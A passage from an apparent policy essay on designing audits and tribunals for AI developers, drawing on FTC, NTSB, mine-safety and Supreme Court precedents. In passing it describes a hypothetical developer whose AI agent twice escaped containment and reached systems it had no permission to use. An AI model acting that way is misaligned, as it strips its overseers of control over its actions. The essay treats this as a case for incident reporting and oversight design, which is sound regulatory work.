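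**Time limits** matter because an open inquiry can scare off investors even if it never leads to a charge. Under FTC rules, a company that has heard nothing in writing from the agency for twelve months may stop preserving documents. A deadline for the whole inquiry would protect companies better, but they could stall until it passed unless late answers extended it.

**Published statistics** could show how often each kind of trigger led to an audit, how long audits took and what they found. They would reveal little about favouritism among so few developers. If an audit body made four random choices a year from six companies, with repeats allowed, any given company would have about a 13% chance of being picked at least twice. A company that had criticised the government and was audited twice in a year therefore could not prove much from the count. Publishing statistics may also lead auditors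 to look for minor faults that are easy to count.

**Secure funding** makes it harder for politicians to punish an audit body for an unwelcome finding, but it also weakens elected officials' control over that body. Legislators can still cut the funding by changing the statute that provides it. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve instead of an annual budget. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024, but the next year Congress cut the maximum the bureau can draw by almost half. If developers pay a levy, the government should collect it like a tax, so that no company can threaten to withhold its share.

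Rotating staff makes it harder for inspectors and companies to grow close, but each time an inspector leaves, a successor may need months to learn the systems their predecessor knew. Cooling-off periods make it harder to recruit people who may want to work at a laboratory later.

A narrow scope and a deadline give small firms some relief, but they also need help with costs. Under the Equal Access to Justice Act, a company with up to 500 employees and a net worth of up to $7 million can recover its legal costs after winning a case against the federal government, unless the government's position was substantially justified. Many AI start-ups have raised too much money to qualify, so an audit law would need a higher net-worth limit.

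### Should the investigator also decide?

Wisconsin's medical board investigated Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee, and then planned to decide whether to suspend his licence. He argued that people who had investigated him could not judge him fairly. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court unanimously held that letting the same officials investigate and judge a case does not by itself violate the Constitution. Courts presume that officials are honest, so the accused has to show specific facts that create a real risk of bias. The Court pointed out that a judge may issue an arrest warrant and later preside over the trial.

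Letting the same officials bring a case and judge it can be lawful and still be a poor arrangement. FTC commissioners vote on whether to accuse a company and can later hear the appeal in the same case. Joshua Wright, then a commissioner, calculated in 2015 that for almost two decades they had found against the company in every such appeal, even when the agency's own administrative judge had cleared it. Choosing strong cases should lead an agency to win most of them, but it doesn't easily explain why the commissioners overturned every loss. In *NCLA Asks D.C. Circuit to Affirm that Courts Can Hear Constitutional Cases* (2026), a lawyer for the New Civil Liberties Alliance, which campaigns against agency power, objects to "a commission acting as both the prosecutor and the judge".

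In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court limited the power of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to impose fines through its own judges. The SEC had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors, tried the case before one of those judges, and fined him and his firm $300,000. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had a right to a jury because the accusation resembled an ordinary fraud claim and the fine was meant to punish.

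The *Jarkesy* ruling does not stop an agency from investigating, and it concerned fines, not orders to fix a problem. The Court also left standing *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which let an agency tribunal impose fines for breaking workplace safety rules because those duties were new and had no equivalent in common law. A duty to keep logs or admit auditors looks similar, so a tribunal could probably fine a developer for breaking it. Lying to customers about safeguards looks more like fraud, so a fine for it might require a jury. The constitutional right in *Jarkesy* doesn't bind state courts, although states have their own jury rules.

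### Accident investigators who cannot punish

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American air crashes but cannot fine an airline or ground its planes. It establishes the probable cause and recommends changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration makes and enforces the rules. The NTSB began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation. Congress made it fully independent in the 1970s because its investigators may have to criticise the department.

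National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigations have no opposing sides. Airlines and manufacturers supply technical experts, but they may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them. By law, nobody may use any part of a board report in a lawsuit for damages arising from the accident. NTSB regulations distinguish that report, which gives the board's conclusions, from the investigators' factual reports, which courts may admit. NTSB staff may testify about facts they observed, but they may not give opinions about the cause.

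These rules encourage frankness, because a company can help explain a crash without building a case against itself. But they protect companies less than they seem to. The ban covers suits for damages but doesn't extend to every enforcement case, and the FAA learns the facts as they emerge because it takes part in NTSB investigations. The ban also makes suits harder for victims, who have to prove the cause again with their own experts.

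Under this approach, an investigator of AI incidents could start without a complaint but would need to hear of an event. Aviation rules require operators to report certain listed incidents immediately, such as a fire in flight, even if nobody is hurt. A similar list for AI could include any case in which an agent reached a system it had no permission to use. The hypothetical developer's managers would then have to report both escapes, even though they had fixed the faults. But if they kept quiet, an investigator without routine access might never find out.

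### An inspector and a separate judge

American mine safety law combines routine inspection with an independent tribunal. Federal inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year and cite the violations they find. A mine operator can contest a citation before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, which does not employ the inspectors. One of its judges hears both sides, and the loser can ask the commission and then a federal court to review the decision.

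An AI inspectorate could use a tribunal in the same way. Suppose an inspector at the hypothetical developer asks for every run that ended early, finds the two escapes, and concludes that the company broke a duty to investigate them properly. The company replies that its quick repairs were enough. The tribunal would then have a real dispute to decide, even though no outsider was harmed or complained. The inspectorate has a reason to test the company's account, and the company's lawyers can challenge the inspector's reading of the logs. The tribunal could also rule on earlier objections, such as a claim that the inspector had asked for too much.

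The usual objection is that two bodies are slower than one, and mine safety enforcement in the United States supports it. After Congress raised penalties in 2006, operators contested many more citations, and by early 2010 about 16,000 cases were waiting for a ruling. Regulators counted only final violations when deciding which mines had a pattern of serious breaches, so an operator could delay tougher treatment by contesting its citations. In April 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, whose operator had contested many citations. Nobody can know whether faster rulings would have prevented the explosion.

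Part of the delay is avoidable. A mine operator has to fix a hazard while it contests the citation, and inspectors can order miners out of immediate danger before any hearing. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would work similarly for AI. But under the general workplace safety law, an employer who contests a citation in good faith can usually wait for the final decision before fixing the hazard. An AI law should follow the mining rule for containment faults, because an agent could escape again during the dispute.

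A tribunal can also stall because politicians leave its seats empty. The commission that hears workplace safety appeals lost its quorum in April 2023 and could not decide cases for more than two years. To prevent this, an AI law could say that when the tribunal has too few members to review the first judge's decision, that decision takes effect and can be appealed directly to a federal court.
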